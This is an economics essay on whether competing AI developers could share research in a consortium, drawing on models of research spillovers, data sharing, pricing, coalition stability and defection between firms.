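Firms may be unwilling to let a joint committee set their research budgets. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, studied cost sharing as another way to get a similar result. Each member still chooses how much research to do, but its partners reimburse part of the cost. A firm that pays only half the cost of its experiments will run more of them.

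If two firms share their findings fully and split research costs equally, each gets half of the total benefit of its research and pays half of the cost, so it chooses the amount that is best for the pair. In the example above, this raises each firm's research from 1.43 to 4.00, the same as under a joint budget. Katz shows that with *n* members and full sharing, each should pay 1/*n* of the cost of its own research.

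The way firms split research costs has to match how much they share their findings. If two firms split the costs equally but keep their findings private, so that β stays at 0.2, each uses research partly funded by its partner to take that partner's customers. Research rises to 7.69 per firm, and each firm spends about 59 on it while earning only 41 from sales. If firms can't share their results at all, they would do better to charge each other for doing research, which the model also allows.

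A consortium could reimburse some kinds of AI research more easily than others. It can meter chip time, but it can't easily tell whether an experiment served the joint project or only the member that ran it. Exchanging patent licences or methods for free wouldn't require this accounting, but in Katz's model it lowers innovation regardless of the number of firms, because nobody pays for anyone else's research. Katz finds that industry-wide agreements tend to be most beneficial when members compete little in the product market, findings already leak between them, sharing is technically easy and the research is basic.

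Members would also keep doing their own research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do joint and separate research at the same time, and finds that each kind encourages the other. In the model, the joint project gets between 20% and 80% of total research spending, and its share grows with the spillover.

### How much leaks between AI developers

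Nobody has measured β for AI firms, but findings clearly spread between them. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. Firms publish papers, although they choose what to leave out, and some release their models' weights.

Distillation is harder for the leader to control. A follower sends many prompts to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. The follower gets some of the model's abilities but not the methods behind them, so it still has to develop those methods for its next model. It can also only copy a model it can query. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer list distillation among the ways Chinese developers benefit from American work, along with espionage, returning researchers, smuggled chips and reinforcement-learning environments bought from suppliers. They think distillation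 deserves particular attention because it plausibly has a large effect and is relatively fixable.

In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models, even as American firms accuse Chinese ones of copying.

How long a lead lasts gives some indication of β. According to Raschka, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best proprietary models when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI found that open models' average lag rose from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older proprietary one unless the proprietary model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the 2026 average is six months.

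Leads last longer in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page shows open-weight models about seven months behind the frontier on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

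To estimate the spillover, β, from these lags, suppose a finding stays useful for *T* months and reaches rivals after *m* months. Rivals then benefit for the remaining *T* − *m* months, so β is about 1 − *m*/*T*. If a finding is useful for a year, a four-month lag gives a β of 0.67, a six-month lag gives 0.5 and a nine-month lag gives 0.25. The measured lags therefore fall on both sides of the threshold for identical products. This probably overstates β, because followers catch up partly through their own research. The one-year useful life is also a guess. Anthropic replaces its best model more often than that, though a good training method can outlast several models.

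The spillover can also change. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as American firms crack down on distillation. Such a lag would suggest that distillation had been helping Chinese developers a good deal, but it alone wouldn't show how much, because export controls are also limiting their access to chips.

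β probably also differs between kinds of research. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that general, early-stage research leaks more than specific development work. By that reasoning, joint budgets would be more likely to raise spending on general training methods than on adapting a model to one firm's product.

The model uses the same β for both firms, but findings from the best AI model on the market are more useful to followers than followers' findings are to the leader. Suppose 80% of the benefit of firm L's research reaches its rival, but only 20% of the benefit of the rival's research reaches L, and the other numbers stay as before. When the firms choose separately, L does 1.27 units of research and its rival does 3.36. When they choose jointly, L does 2.62 and the rival 2.40. The joint budget shifts research towards L, whose findings help both firms. Total profit rises,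 but L's own profit falls slightly, so its rival would have to pay it to agree.

### Prizes, breakthroughs and users

In these models, research brings steady improvements and every firm keeps selling afterwards. AI developers may instead be competing for a prize that goes mostly to whoever makes a breakthrough first. Suppose two firms pursue a prize worth $40 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total research spending. Each does best to spend $10 billion if the other does the same. If one or the other is certain to win however little they spend, a joint budget could be close to zero, because the research only decides which firm wins. Hinloopen makes a similar point about patent races, which firms may collectively decide not to enter. A joint budget could therefore cut research sharply even if findings leak a lot. The cut would be smaller if more research also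 made the breakthrough more likely or brought it sooner.

Firms may also agree to do less research when new products mainly replace those they already sell, as Hinloopen notes. New AI models often replace their developers' older ones. A better joint model would take sales from every member's current model, and firms deciding together would count all of those losses.

Firms in a consortium might take on risky research that none of them would try alone. In the two-stage model, a given amount of research always brings the same improvement, but most AI experiments fail. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of success, and success would raise the profits of any firm using the result by $8 billion. One firm working alone would turn the project down because its expected gain is only $800 million. Three firms that split the cost and share the result have a combined expected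 gain of $2.4 billion, provided they don't lose it by competing harder with each other. Joint budgets might therefore raise research spending by more than the two-stage model predicts.

The model also puts all research before any sales, whereas AI developers keep improving their models after release and learn from how customers use them. Hinloopen cites the economist Paul Geroski's argument that research needs this feedback to find profitable directions. A consortium that only did research would depend on its members to report how their customers use the AI model, and each member would be giving competitors information about its customers.

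## How sharing a model changes prices and profits

In the two-stage model, firms can profit from exchanging findings partly because they compete by choosing how much to produce. AI developers usually post a price and serve anyone who pays it. If two of them sell equally good models, either can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, and the price war may cost them more than they saved by sharing.

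Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, modelled two firms that sell access to models of different quality. They looked for a way to share that never lowers either firm's revenue, because they assumed a firm would defect if it lost revenue.

### Two models and two prices

Let q_h be the quality of the leader's model and q_l the quality of the follower's. Quality is one minus a model's average error on the tasks customers care about, and lies between 0 and 1. At equal prices everyone would choose the better model, but some customers care about quality more than others. A customer who puts a value *v* on quality gets *vq* − *p* from a model of quality *q* at price *p*, and buys nothing if neither model is worth its price. The values of *v* are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

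A customer is indifferent between the two models when *v* equals (p_h − p_l)/(q_h − q_l), and everyone with a higher *v* buys from the leader. The follower sells to customers below that point, down to those with *v* equal to p_l/q_l, who are indifferent between its model and nothing. If each firm sets the price that earns it the most given the other's price, they charge

p_h = 2q_h(q_h − q_l)/(4q_h − q_l)

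p_l = q_l(q_h − q_l)/(4q_h − q_l)

Multiplying each price by the share of customers who pay it gives the two firms' revenues:

U_h = 4q_h²(q_h − q_l)/(4q_h − q_l)²

U_l = q_l·q_h(q_h − q_l)/(4q_h − q_l)²

Suppose the leader's quality is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.15. The leader charges 0.24 and sells to 53% of customers. The follower charges 0.03 and sells to 27%, and the rest buy nothing. Revenue per potential customer is 0.128 for the leader and 0.008 for the follower, so a model four times as good earns sixteen times as much.

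The leader earns more when its own model improves and less when the follower's does. The follower also earns more when the leader's model improves, because the leader then raises its price, which lets the follower charge more too. But the follower gains from improving its own model only until that model reaches 4/7 of the leader's quality. After that, the two models are so similar that the follower loses more from falling prices than it gains from extra sales.

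### Who gains from sharing

The table extends the example by assuming that a firm with access to both firms' data can reach a quality of 0.9.

| Arrangement | Leader's quality | Follower's quality | Leader's revenue | Follower's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.128 | 0.008 |
| Only the follower shares | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.204 | 0.009 |
| Only the leader shares | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.088 | 0.012 |
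| Both share everything | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Both share, follower's quality capped | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.175 | 0.016 |

Full sharing gives both firms the best possible AI model but no revenue, because each keeps undercutting the other until the price reaches zero. If the economic model included a cost of serving each request, the price would fall to that cost instead. Customers would be about four times better off than without sharing, but neither firm could recover what it spent on training.

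If only the follower shares, both firms earn more. The follower gains just 6% or so in this example, entirely because the leader charges a higher price. Even a small cost of sharing could cancel that gain.

If only the leader shares, it helps a competitor and gets nothing back. Even if the follower stops improving at 4/7 of the leader's quality, where the follower's revenue peaks, as the table assumes, the leader loses about a third of its revenue. To make up that loss with the follower still at that ratio, the leader would have to raise its own quality from 0.6 to about 0.88. The follower's quality would then be 0.50, and its revenue would more than double to 0.018. A leader can therefore help a follower a great deal without losing revenue, but only if the follower's data also greatly improve the leader's model.

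### A bargain that keeps the follower behind

The last row of the table shows the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed for dividing the gains from a deal. It maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, here (U_h − 0.128)(U_l − 0.008). The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the solution avoids very lopsided deals. It is the only solution that meets four conditions: it leaves no gain unused, treats the two sides alike, doesn't depend on the units in which each measures its gains, and doesn't change if someone removes an option that the two sides would not have chosen.

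In the example, the leader reaches the maximum quality of 0.9, while the follower reaches only about 0.32. The leader's revenue rises by 36% and the follower's almost doubles.

Werner and colleagues' algorithm approaches this point in rounds. The leader first improves its model using what both firms' data show about its errors. The follower then calculates how much it can improve its own model without pushing the leader's revenue below the previous round's level, and trains no further than that. If the leader improves by 3%, from 0.6 to 0.618, the follower may go from 0.15 to about 0.177. If the leader reaches its maximum too soon, it has no further gains to offset the follower's progress, and the follower gets stuck below the agreed quality. The proof therefore limits the leader to improvements of about 3% a round.

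A follower that starts above its agreed quality gets no improvement. The agreed quality is at most 4/7 of the best attainable, because beyond that point a better follower lowers both firms' revenue. OpenAI might well start above that level, since its best model scores close to Anthropic's, though test scores don't translate directly into the quality customers pay for.

Werner and colleagues tested their algorithm on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each simulated firm had 1,000 images. The digits 0 to 5 made up 80% of one firm's images and 20% of the other's, so only the two sets combined matched the test images. One firm got a head start in training and became the leader. With full sharing, the two models became equally good and both firms' revenues fell to zero. With the algorithm, both models improved, neither firm lost revenue and the ratio of the models' qualities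 approached the Nash solution.

However, the revenues were calculated with the formulas above, not observed from real customers, so the test shows only that the algorithm works as designed. The paper also reports that both firms earned more than when only the follower shared. The leader's gain conflicts with the formulas, in which the leader always earns less if the follower's model is better and the leader's own quality is the same. The difference probably comes from how far each model had been trained.

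The algorithm also assumes that the firms trust each other and report honestly, which is a strong assumption for competitors. To calculate how the leader's model should change, the follower has to run that model on its own data, so it needs a copy of the weights unless a trusted third party does the calculation. A follower with a copy could sell it in place of its own, worse model. Training with DiLoCo would create the same problem.

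Firms might also send each other bad information. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) analysed joint training in which each participant benefits from its own accuracy and from its rivals' errors. A participant's best strategy was often to add so much noise to its contributions that joint training became useless, because each could correct for its own noise but not for anyone else's. The paper proposes payments that penalize cheating and cancel out on average when everyone is honest. These worked in tests on handwriting and Twitter data, which are far easier to check than a rival's research findings.

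### Sharing data between competitors

The price war in Werner and colleagues' model happens because the two firms' products differ only in quality. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, allowed products to differ in other ways. In their model, two firms, such as taxi companies, use their data to train models that lower their costs, and each decides whether to exchange all its data with the other. With *n* data points, a firm's unit cost is *a* + *b*/nᵏ. The exponent *k* is small when the task is hard to learn, so extra data keep lowering costs for longer.

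Let *s* measure product similarity from 0 to 1, as θ does in Hinloopen's model. If the firms compete by choosing quantities, the leader gains from the exchange when

(2 − s) × (its own cost saving) > s × (the cost advantage it gives up)

If the firms compete on price, 2 − s becomes 2 − s − s². This is zero for interchangeable products, so the leader never gains, however much data it receives, which agrees with Werner and colleagues' result for full sharing. If the products are differentiated or the firms compete on quantity, both firms can have equally good models and still make a profit.

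The next table applies these conditions to several cases. It shows how much data the follower must have, as a percentage of the leader's, before the leader gains from a full exchange.

| | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderately similar products (*s* = 0.5), hard task (*k* = 0.5)** | 44% | 48% |
| **Moderately similar products, easy task (*k* = 1)** | 50% | 53% |
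| **Very similar products (*s* = 0.9), hard task** | 63% | 85% |
| **Very similar products, easy task** | 67% | 87% |

A harder task makes the leader more willing to share, but in these cases it changes the threshold by only two to six percentage points. Product similarity matters much more, especially when firms compete on price. A leading chatbot company that competes on price with similar chatbots would exchange data only with a near equal. If the products complement each other, so that higher sales of one help the other, sharing is always profitable.

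Firms can agree in more cases if they can share only part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov modelled this with Nash bargaining, assuming that the firms compete by choosing quantities. They found that the firm with less data (the follower) shares all of it, while the firm with more (the leader) shares only part. When the products are very similar and the task is hard, their approximate formula implies that the leader shares 23% of its data with a follower that has half as much, but only 0.4% with one that has a tenth as much.

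A newer proposal keeps the ratio between firms' accuracies constant. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) models firms that compete on accuracy and don't set prices, like a booking site that recommends hotels but lets them set their own rates. The firm with the most data receives everyone else's, and each of the others receives enough to improve in the same proportion. If pooling raises the leader's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6, a follower at 0.25 gets enough data to reach 0.3. Relative market shares stay the same and every firm's profit grows by the same percentage.

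The same rule works in the revenue formulas, even though firms set prices there. If both firms improve by half, to 0.9 and 0.225, their revenues also rise by half. The Nash solution gives the follower a larger gain and the leader a smaller one.

In simulations with hotel searches from the booking site Expedia, the proportional rule raised profits by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains for hard predictions and firms of similar size. A single firm that understated its data could gain no more than 0.04%, and two doing so at once no more than 1.4%. But the rule assumes that all firms hold the same kind of data, and it needs an accurate estimate of how much each amount of data is worth. The researchers made this estimate by training many small models, an approach that would be very expensive at the frontier. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes an earlier scheme with a looser rule, under which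 no member's market share may fall below a negotiated limit.

### What happens when firms sell the same model

Open-weight models offer a partial test of the zero-revenue result, because many companies sell access to the same model. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) compared the prices of companies hosting Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The cheapest charged $0.20 per million tokens, the median was about $0.70 and the most expensive charged $2.90. Such differences could not last if customers saw these services as identical and shopped around.

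Part of the explanation is that hosts can make different products from the same weights. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They found that hosts that generate text faster tend to charge more for the same model. MIRI suggests that customers may also pay for reliability, or use an expensive host because they already have a contract with it. But list prices don't show how much each host sells, and the expensive hosts may have few customers.

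The overall price level is closer to what Werner and colleagues predict. Open models cost roughly 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, according to Demirer and colleagues. Some of that discount probably reflects weaknesses that the tests miss, since closed models still had about three-quarters of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. But competition between hosts also keeps prices low. Hosts can accept low prices because they didn't pay for training. A consortium member that helped pay for a model and then sold it in competition with its partners could earn a margin on serving it and still never recover its share of the training cost.

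Closed models that several cloud companies sell cost almost the same from each one, usually because contracts with the developer require it. Rival members of a consortium could avoid a price war by agreeing on a common price, but that would plainly be collusion.

Scarce computing power can also stop a price war. Suppose two firms sell the same model of quality 0.9, and each has enough chips to serve only 30% of customers. Neither gains by undercutting the other, because it couldn't serve the extra customers. The price settles at 0.36, where 60% of customers want to buy, and each firm earns 0.108 instead of nothing. Even Anthropic is short of chips at peak hours. But scarcity would protect prices less as consortium members added chips, and each member would want to add them as long as the price stayed well above its costs.

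Differences between products may last longer. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every use, from programming to translation. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mostly took customers from older Sonnets. In their data from Microsoft's cloud service, over half of business customers used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did more than 90% of their work with one. Such customers may not switch to save a few per cent. Consortium members that share a pretrained model but do their own post-training could keep many of these differences.

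Differences between their products can protect consortium members' revenue, but may not reward them for improving the shared model. Suppose two members sell equally good models with different styles, and customers' tastes range evenly from one style to the other. Customers at each extreme would pay $2 more for their preferred style than for the other. In a standard economic model, both firms charge $2 above their serving cost, however good the shared model is. If every customer already buys from one of them, all the benefit of a better shared model goes to customers. The members gain from improving it only if this attracts new customers or takes some from firms outside the consortium.

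### Which firms can afford to share

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most revenue to lose by sharing one model, because they sell to many of the same customers at prices well above those of open models. They could keep some of that revenue if their products stayed different.

Followers have less to lose, but a joint model won't necessarily earn them anything. Suppose two followers overtake the leader with a joint model of quality 0.9 while the leader stays at 0.6. If both sell it in the same form and have plenty of chips, they compete its price down to zero, just as they would if it were worse than the leader's. If they sold it through a single outlet, they would earn 0.108 to divide between them. But they would then no longer compete with each other for the model's customers, which is harder to justify to a competition authority than joint research. Followers that want to keep selling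 independently are safer sharing the costly early stages and building different products on top.

Companies that use models without selling them are in the best position to gain from sharing one. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) describes firms that improve a technology, such as warehouse robots, by using it, and can either pool the resulting data or keep them. In this setting, pooling always raises the firms' profits if they don't affect the prices at which the others sell. A bank, a carmaker and a hospital that share a model would meet this condition.

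Two competing banks might not profit from sharing a model. If a shared model lets competing firms produce more, the price of their product falls. When Tong and Manea hold each firm's capacity fixed, pooling is profitable only if customers respond strongly enough to the lower price for total revenue to rise. Suppose pooling raises an industry's output by 20%. Revenue grows by about 10% if a 1% price cut raises demand by 2%, but falls by about 17% if the same cut raises demand by only 0.5%.

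The market for AI itself seems to be near the dividing line. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one host cuts its price for a model by 1%, its sales of that model grow by slightly more than 1% in the short run. Some of those sales come from other hosts, so the market as a whole probably responds less. In that case, firms that sell AI would earn less in total if they all became more efficient. Spending on AI has risen even though computing has become cheaper, which suggests that the response may be stronger over several years.

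Firms also have good reason to share a model if they sell something customers need alongside it. NVIDIA earns its money from chips, so it can give away its Nemotron models and benefit if more companies run them.

Users might benefit from a consortium even if they never switch to its model. In the Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?*, a cheap open model attracts the customers who value AI least, while those who value it most stay with the premium model. The premium firm does best by cutting its prices for customers in between. Companies would get that discount whether or not they had paid for the consortium.

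## Which coalitions form, and why members free-ride or defect

A company that benefits from a consortium whether or not it pays has little reason to pay. If enough companies think this way, the consortium never starts, even if they would all be better off with it. Once a consortium does start, members can still leave for better prospects outside, or stay but hold back their best work.

### Free-riding in a group of five

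Suppose five firms can each pay 1 towards a joint AI model, and every contribution makes the model worth 0.4 more to each firm that uses it. If the consortium publishes the weights, all five firms benefit from every contribution, whether or not they paid. A firm that pays gets back only 0.4 from its own contribution, so it does better by paying nothing, whatever the others do. As a result, nobody pays and the model isn't built, even though each firm would have received a model worth 2 for its payment of 1 if all five had paid.

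The table compares publishing the weights with keeping them for the firms that pay.

| Firms that pay | Payoff to each that pays | Payoff to each that doesn't, open weights | Payoff to each that doesn't, members-only weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | – | – |

If only members get the model, a coalition of three or more of the five firms is profitable for its members. Once two firms have joined, each of the others gains by joining too, so all five end up as members. But the first two lose money until a third joins, and neither wants to go first. The firms can avoid this risk with a contract that takes effect only when three have signed.

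Such a contract can also keep an open consortium from failing. If three firms sign and the project ends when any of them withdraws, each gets 0.2 by paying and nothing by withdrawing. A fourth firm would get 0.6 as a member but 1.2 by free-riding, so it stays out. The consortium therefore has three members, and the two firms that pay nothing gain the most.

An open consortium can instead offer its members extras, such as the early access and say in development that Lambert suggests. In this example, the extras would have to be worth at least 0.6 to each member, more than the 0.4 a firm gets from its own contribution to the model. Alternatively, one firm may gain enough to contribute even if nobody else does. A chip maker would do so if it earned 1.2 from every contribution because a better free model sold more chips. NVIDIA may be in roughly this position.

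Keeping the weights private doesn't fully solve the problem if outsiders can copy the model's abilities through distillation or hire the consortium's researchers. If a share *s* of the benefit leaks to outsiders, the fifth firm gets 1 by joining the other four and 1.6*s* by staying out, so it joins only if *s* is below 0.625. The spillover estimated earlier from a four-month lag was 0.67, which would be enough to keep the firm out.

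*Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* compares research coalitions that any firm may join with ones whose members can reject applicants. When spillovers are high, coalitions that can reject applicants lead to more research. Under either rule, free-riding usually prevents all firms from forming a single coalition, even though such a coalition would be best for society. The paper therefore supports government subsidies for consortia that do basic research.

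### Stable coalitions and the core

Economists first worked out conditions for a stable coalition by studying cartels. In d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, some of the firms in an industry restrict their output to raise the price, and the rest sell as much as they like at that price. Let M(k) be a member's profit and O(k) an outsider's when the coalition has *k* members. The coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

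O(k − 1) ≤ M(k)

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

M(k + 1) ≤ O(k)

A stable coalition meets both conditions. In the five-firm example with open weights and no contract, a member that leaves always gains 0.6, so no coalition is internally stable. With members-only weights, the coalition of all five is stable.

In the cartel model, outsiders always earn more than members because they get the higher price without cutting their output. But a stable cartel always exists if the number of firms is finite. The proof starts with a cartel of one and adds a firm whenever an outsider would gain by joining. Each new member gained by joining, so it has no reason to leave. The process stops when no outsider would gain by joining or every firm is a member.

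In one of the paper's examples, with four or more identical firms, the only stable cartel always has three members. With five firms, each member earns 137 and each outsider 151, in thousandths of the paper's units. A member that left would earn 136, because the price would fall, and an outsider that joined would earn 149. No firm therefore gains by leaving or joining on its own, although each would earn 167 if all five were in the cartel.

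These conditions cover one firm leaving or joining at a time, but several firms could leave together and start their own project. Game theorists deal with this by calculating each coalition's worth, which is the total profit its members can earn by cooperating only with each other. A division of all the firms' profits is in the core if every possible group receives at least its worth, so that no group can do better by breaking away. If the core is empty, some group will have a reason to leave however the firms divide the profits.

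A coalition's worth depends on what the outsiders do. *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2014) shows this for firms that set their output jointly. Suppose three identical firms earn 36 together, or 12 each. If one leaves and the other two then stop cooperating, all three compete and the firm that left earns only 9. It would do better to stay, and the equal split is in the core. But if the other two keep cooperating, the firm that left faces a single competitor and earns 16. Each firm would then need at least 16 to stay, or 48 in total, which is more than the 36 available, so the core is empty. Economists represent these differences with a partition function, which lists each coalition's worth for every way the outsiders could group themselves.

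### Associations that hurt outsiders

Unlike a cartel, which helps outsiders, a research consortium can hurt them by making its members more efficient competitors. Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, studied firms that form associations, such as research joint ventures, to lower their costs but still compete with each other. In this model, each additional member lowers the unit cost of everyone in its association by the same amount.

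Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Contractually Stable Alliances*, work through a case with eight identical firms. The table converts their figures into profits.

| How the eight firms group | Profit per firm in the largest association | Profit per firm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 30.9 | – |
| Seven and one | 37.3 | 0.01 |
| Six and two | 38.7 | 4.9 |
| Six, with two firms alone | 41.5 | 2.1 |
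| Five and three | 34.7 | 15.1 |
| Five, two and one | 40.1 | 11.1 in the pair, 5.4 alone |

Customers would do best if all eight firms formed a single association, because that lowers costs the most. But the members of a large association would rather keep some firms out. Admitting a seventh firm to a group of six lowers the members' costs, but it gives a weak competitor the same low costs, and each member's profit falls from 38.7 to 37.3. Members of a five-firm association would each earn 40.1 if the three outsiders stayed separate, but 34.7 if the outsiders formed their own association. When firms propose associations in turn and can't leave once they have agreed, Bloch finds that about three-quarters of the industry form one association and the rest form another, which means a group of six and a group of two when there are eight firms.

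If any firm may join, however, a lone firm facing an association of seven will do so, because it earns almost nothing outside and would earn 30.9 as a member. Every existing member loses when it joins. Mauleon and colleagues recount Yi's result that, with identical firms and open membership, the only Nash equilibrium is a single association of all firms. All eight firms also stay together if a firm needs every partner's consent to leave.

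Open membership therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of model, because firms want to join if the consortium harms outsiders and to stay out if outsiders benefit from it for free. In AI, the outcome probably depends on how soon outsiders can use what the consortium learns. Bloch's model also probably overstates the gains from large groups. The eighth AI developer would probably add less than the second, because much of its data and many of its findings would duplicate what the others already had. Members would then have reason to stop admitting firms sooner than the model predicts.

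AI developers also differ in how much they would gain from each other. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) varies Bloch's model by giving each firm its own cost saving per member. In an example with four firms, the savings are 1, 3, 5 and 6. If the firm with the smallest saving joins the other three, its own unit cost falls by 3 and its competitors' unit costs fall by 14 in total, so it does better outside even though it is free to join. The leader in AI may be in this position, because it already has much of what its partners would bring.

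When Belleflamme changes the second firm's saving from 3 to 2, no arrangement is stable, because in every grouping some firm would prefer to move. The second firm now gains by leaving the group of three to join the outsider, but the resulting pairs are also unstable.

### Why a leader refuses and followers may not

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 20 minus their total output. The leader's unit cost is 4 and the follower's is 10. A research project costs 8 and cuts unit cost by 3 for any firm that has the results. If the leader does the project alone, it earns 79.1 after paying for it and the follower earns 0.1. If they split the cost and share the results, the leader earns 65.4 and the follower 1.4. The leader loses far more from sharing than the follower gains, so the follower can't afford to pay the leader to join.

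If both firms instead start with a unit cost of 7, each earns 24.4 when they share the project and 20.4 when each does it separately.

*Strategic Choice of Partners* (Röller, Siebert and Tombak, 2000) found this pattern in a more general model. A large firm has more reason to do research, because it applies each cost saving to more units. Excluding a smaller rival widens the gap between them, and if the gap is big enough to begin with, no joint venture forms. In the paper's data on ventures that American firms disclosed under a 1984 law on cooperative research, two firms were significantly more likely to be partners if they were similar in size. A later version of the study, *Why Firms Form (or do not Form) RJVS* (Röller, Siebert and Tombak, 2007), also found that sharing costs was an important reason to join.

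Some difference in costs between partners may help a venture. Barba Navaretti (2002) found that a larger cost gap between two firms reduces what they gain from sharing information but increases what they gain from coordinating their research. Among European ventures, the total gain was largest when the gap was moderate. Firms were also more likely to cooperate if they sold competing products but followed complementary lines of research. AI developers that sell similar chatbots but have different technical strengths match this description.

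*Complementary Resources and Cooperative Research* concludes that large firms have more incentive to cooperate than small ones because they are better placed to profit from the results. But it also finds that firms prefer the smallest possible partner, to limit how much they share. A leading AI developer might therefore partner with a small specialist that has a skill it lacks, but refuse to join a consortium of major rivals. In O'Sullivan's *R&D Leadership and Research Joint Ventures*, a joint venture earns more than a research leader in all but a narrow range of cases, where research is cheap and little of it leaks. The leader in that model is the firm that commits to research first, which isn't necessarily the one with the better product.

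Followers can gain by cooperating without the leader. In an extension of the earlier example, the leader has a unit cost of 4, two followers have unit costs of 8, and the price of the project rises to 15. Each follower earns 4 if neither does the project. A follower that did the project alone would be left with 3.1, so neither tries. If they split the bill and share the results, each earns 4.75. The leader's profit falls from 36 to 20.3 because the followers take some of its sales.

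A common rival also gives followers more reason to expand their research. Halmenschlager (2004), in *R&D-cooperating laggards versus a technological leader*, analysed two high-cost firms that do research while a low-cost leader does none. The two firms do more research when they set their budgets together than when they set them separately, provided the spillover between them is above 1/3. In the two-firm model without a leader, the threshold is 1/2.

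The threshold falls because a firm's output in a three-firm market depends more heavily on its own cost. When one follower does a unit of research, its partner's cost falls by β. If the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold, that raises the partner's output by 3β/4, while the follower's own lower cost reduces it by 1/4. The partner therefore gains if β is above 1/3. If findings stay useful for a year, as in the earlier estimate, they must reach the partner within eight months for it to gain. But the leader in AI does research and could respond to a consortium by doing more, so the result is a better guide to the followers' motives than to their chance of catching up.

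### When sharing lasts

Each time a member is due to share something valuable, it can defect. As in the two-firm game described at the start, whether it does depends on δ, the weight it puts on the next round. Let *g* be the one-time gain from defecting and *l* the loss in every later round once the other members stop sharing. Those later losses are worth *l*δ/(1 − δ) today, and sharing lasts if that is at least as much as *g*. Rearranging gives

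δ ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*)

In the earlier game, *g* was 1 and *l* was 2, so the threshold was 1/3. If *g* is 3 and *l* is 1, the threshold is 0.75. Members who exchange findings once a year and put a weight of 0.9 on the following year are above this threshold, so they keep sharing. If they then learn that the relationship has a 20% chance of ending each year, the effective weight falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is below the threshold, and the agreement breaks down.

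A firm that expects a decisive lead may reason in the same way. If it sees a 20% chance each year of a breakthrough that would make its partners' findings useless to it, it gives less weight to being cut off later, even if its estimate is wrong. Its partners may defect first if they believe it will soon stop sharing.

*g* can also rise when a firm sees a chance of a decisive lead, because the finding it is due to share may be the one that puts it ahead. If *g* is 9 and *l* is still 1, the threshold is 0.9, and even the original agreement would have no margin for extra risk. A consortium could therefore work well while progress is steady but fail when a member thinks it is close to a breakthrough, which is when its findings would be worth most to the others.

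Defection is harder to deter the longer it goes unnoticed. If the other members take *T* rounds to discover a defection, the defector gains *g* in each of those rounds, and δ must be at least the *T*-th root of *g*/(*g* + *l*) to deter it. With *g* at 3 and *l* at 1, the threshold is 0.75 if discovery takes one round, 0.87 if it takes two and 0.91 if it takes three. Members with a δ of 0.9 would keep sharing if discovery took two rounds but not if it took three.

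A defector also keeps everything it has already learned, but its former partners can withhold their later findings. The threat of withholding them is stronger when methods become outdated quickly, because the defector will soon need new ones.

A firm could earn more by cheating even under the sharing algorithm that Werner and colleagues call defection-free. In the earlier revenue example, the leader would get 0.204 instead of 0.175 if it took the follower's help and gave nothing back.

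A consortium with more members may find it harder to keep its leading firm. In *Collusive Agreements in Vertically Differentiated Markets*, Marini (2017) studied firms that sell products of different quality and repeatedly decide whether to collude. Having more firms can make collusion easier for those with low- or middle-quality products and harder for the firm with the best product. The model is about product markets, so it only suggests what might happen in a research consortium.

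### Contributions that partners cannot check

The repeated game sustains cooperation only if members can tell who has defected, but a firm can hold back in ways its partners can't see. It might lend competent researchers but keep its best ones, pad its data with machine-written filler, or delay a promising experiment until its obligation to share has expired.

Findings are especially hard to specify in a contract. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi point out that partners often can't foresee what new knowledge a project will produce, or distinguish it from what each of them already knew. An AI developer could therefore claim that it had discovered a training method before it joined. Partners can also threaten to leave unless the terms are renegotiated. A firm that expects to have little bargaining power at that point may share less from the start.

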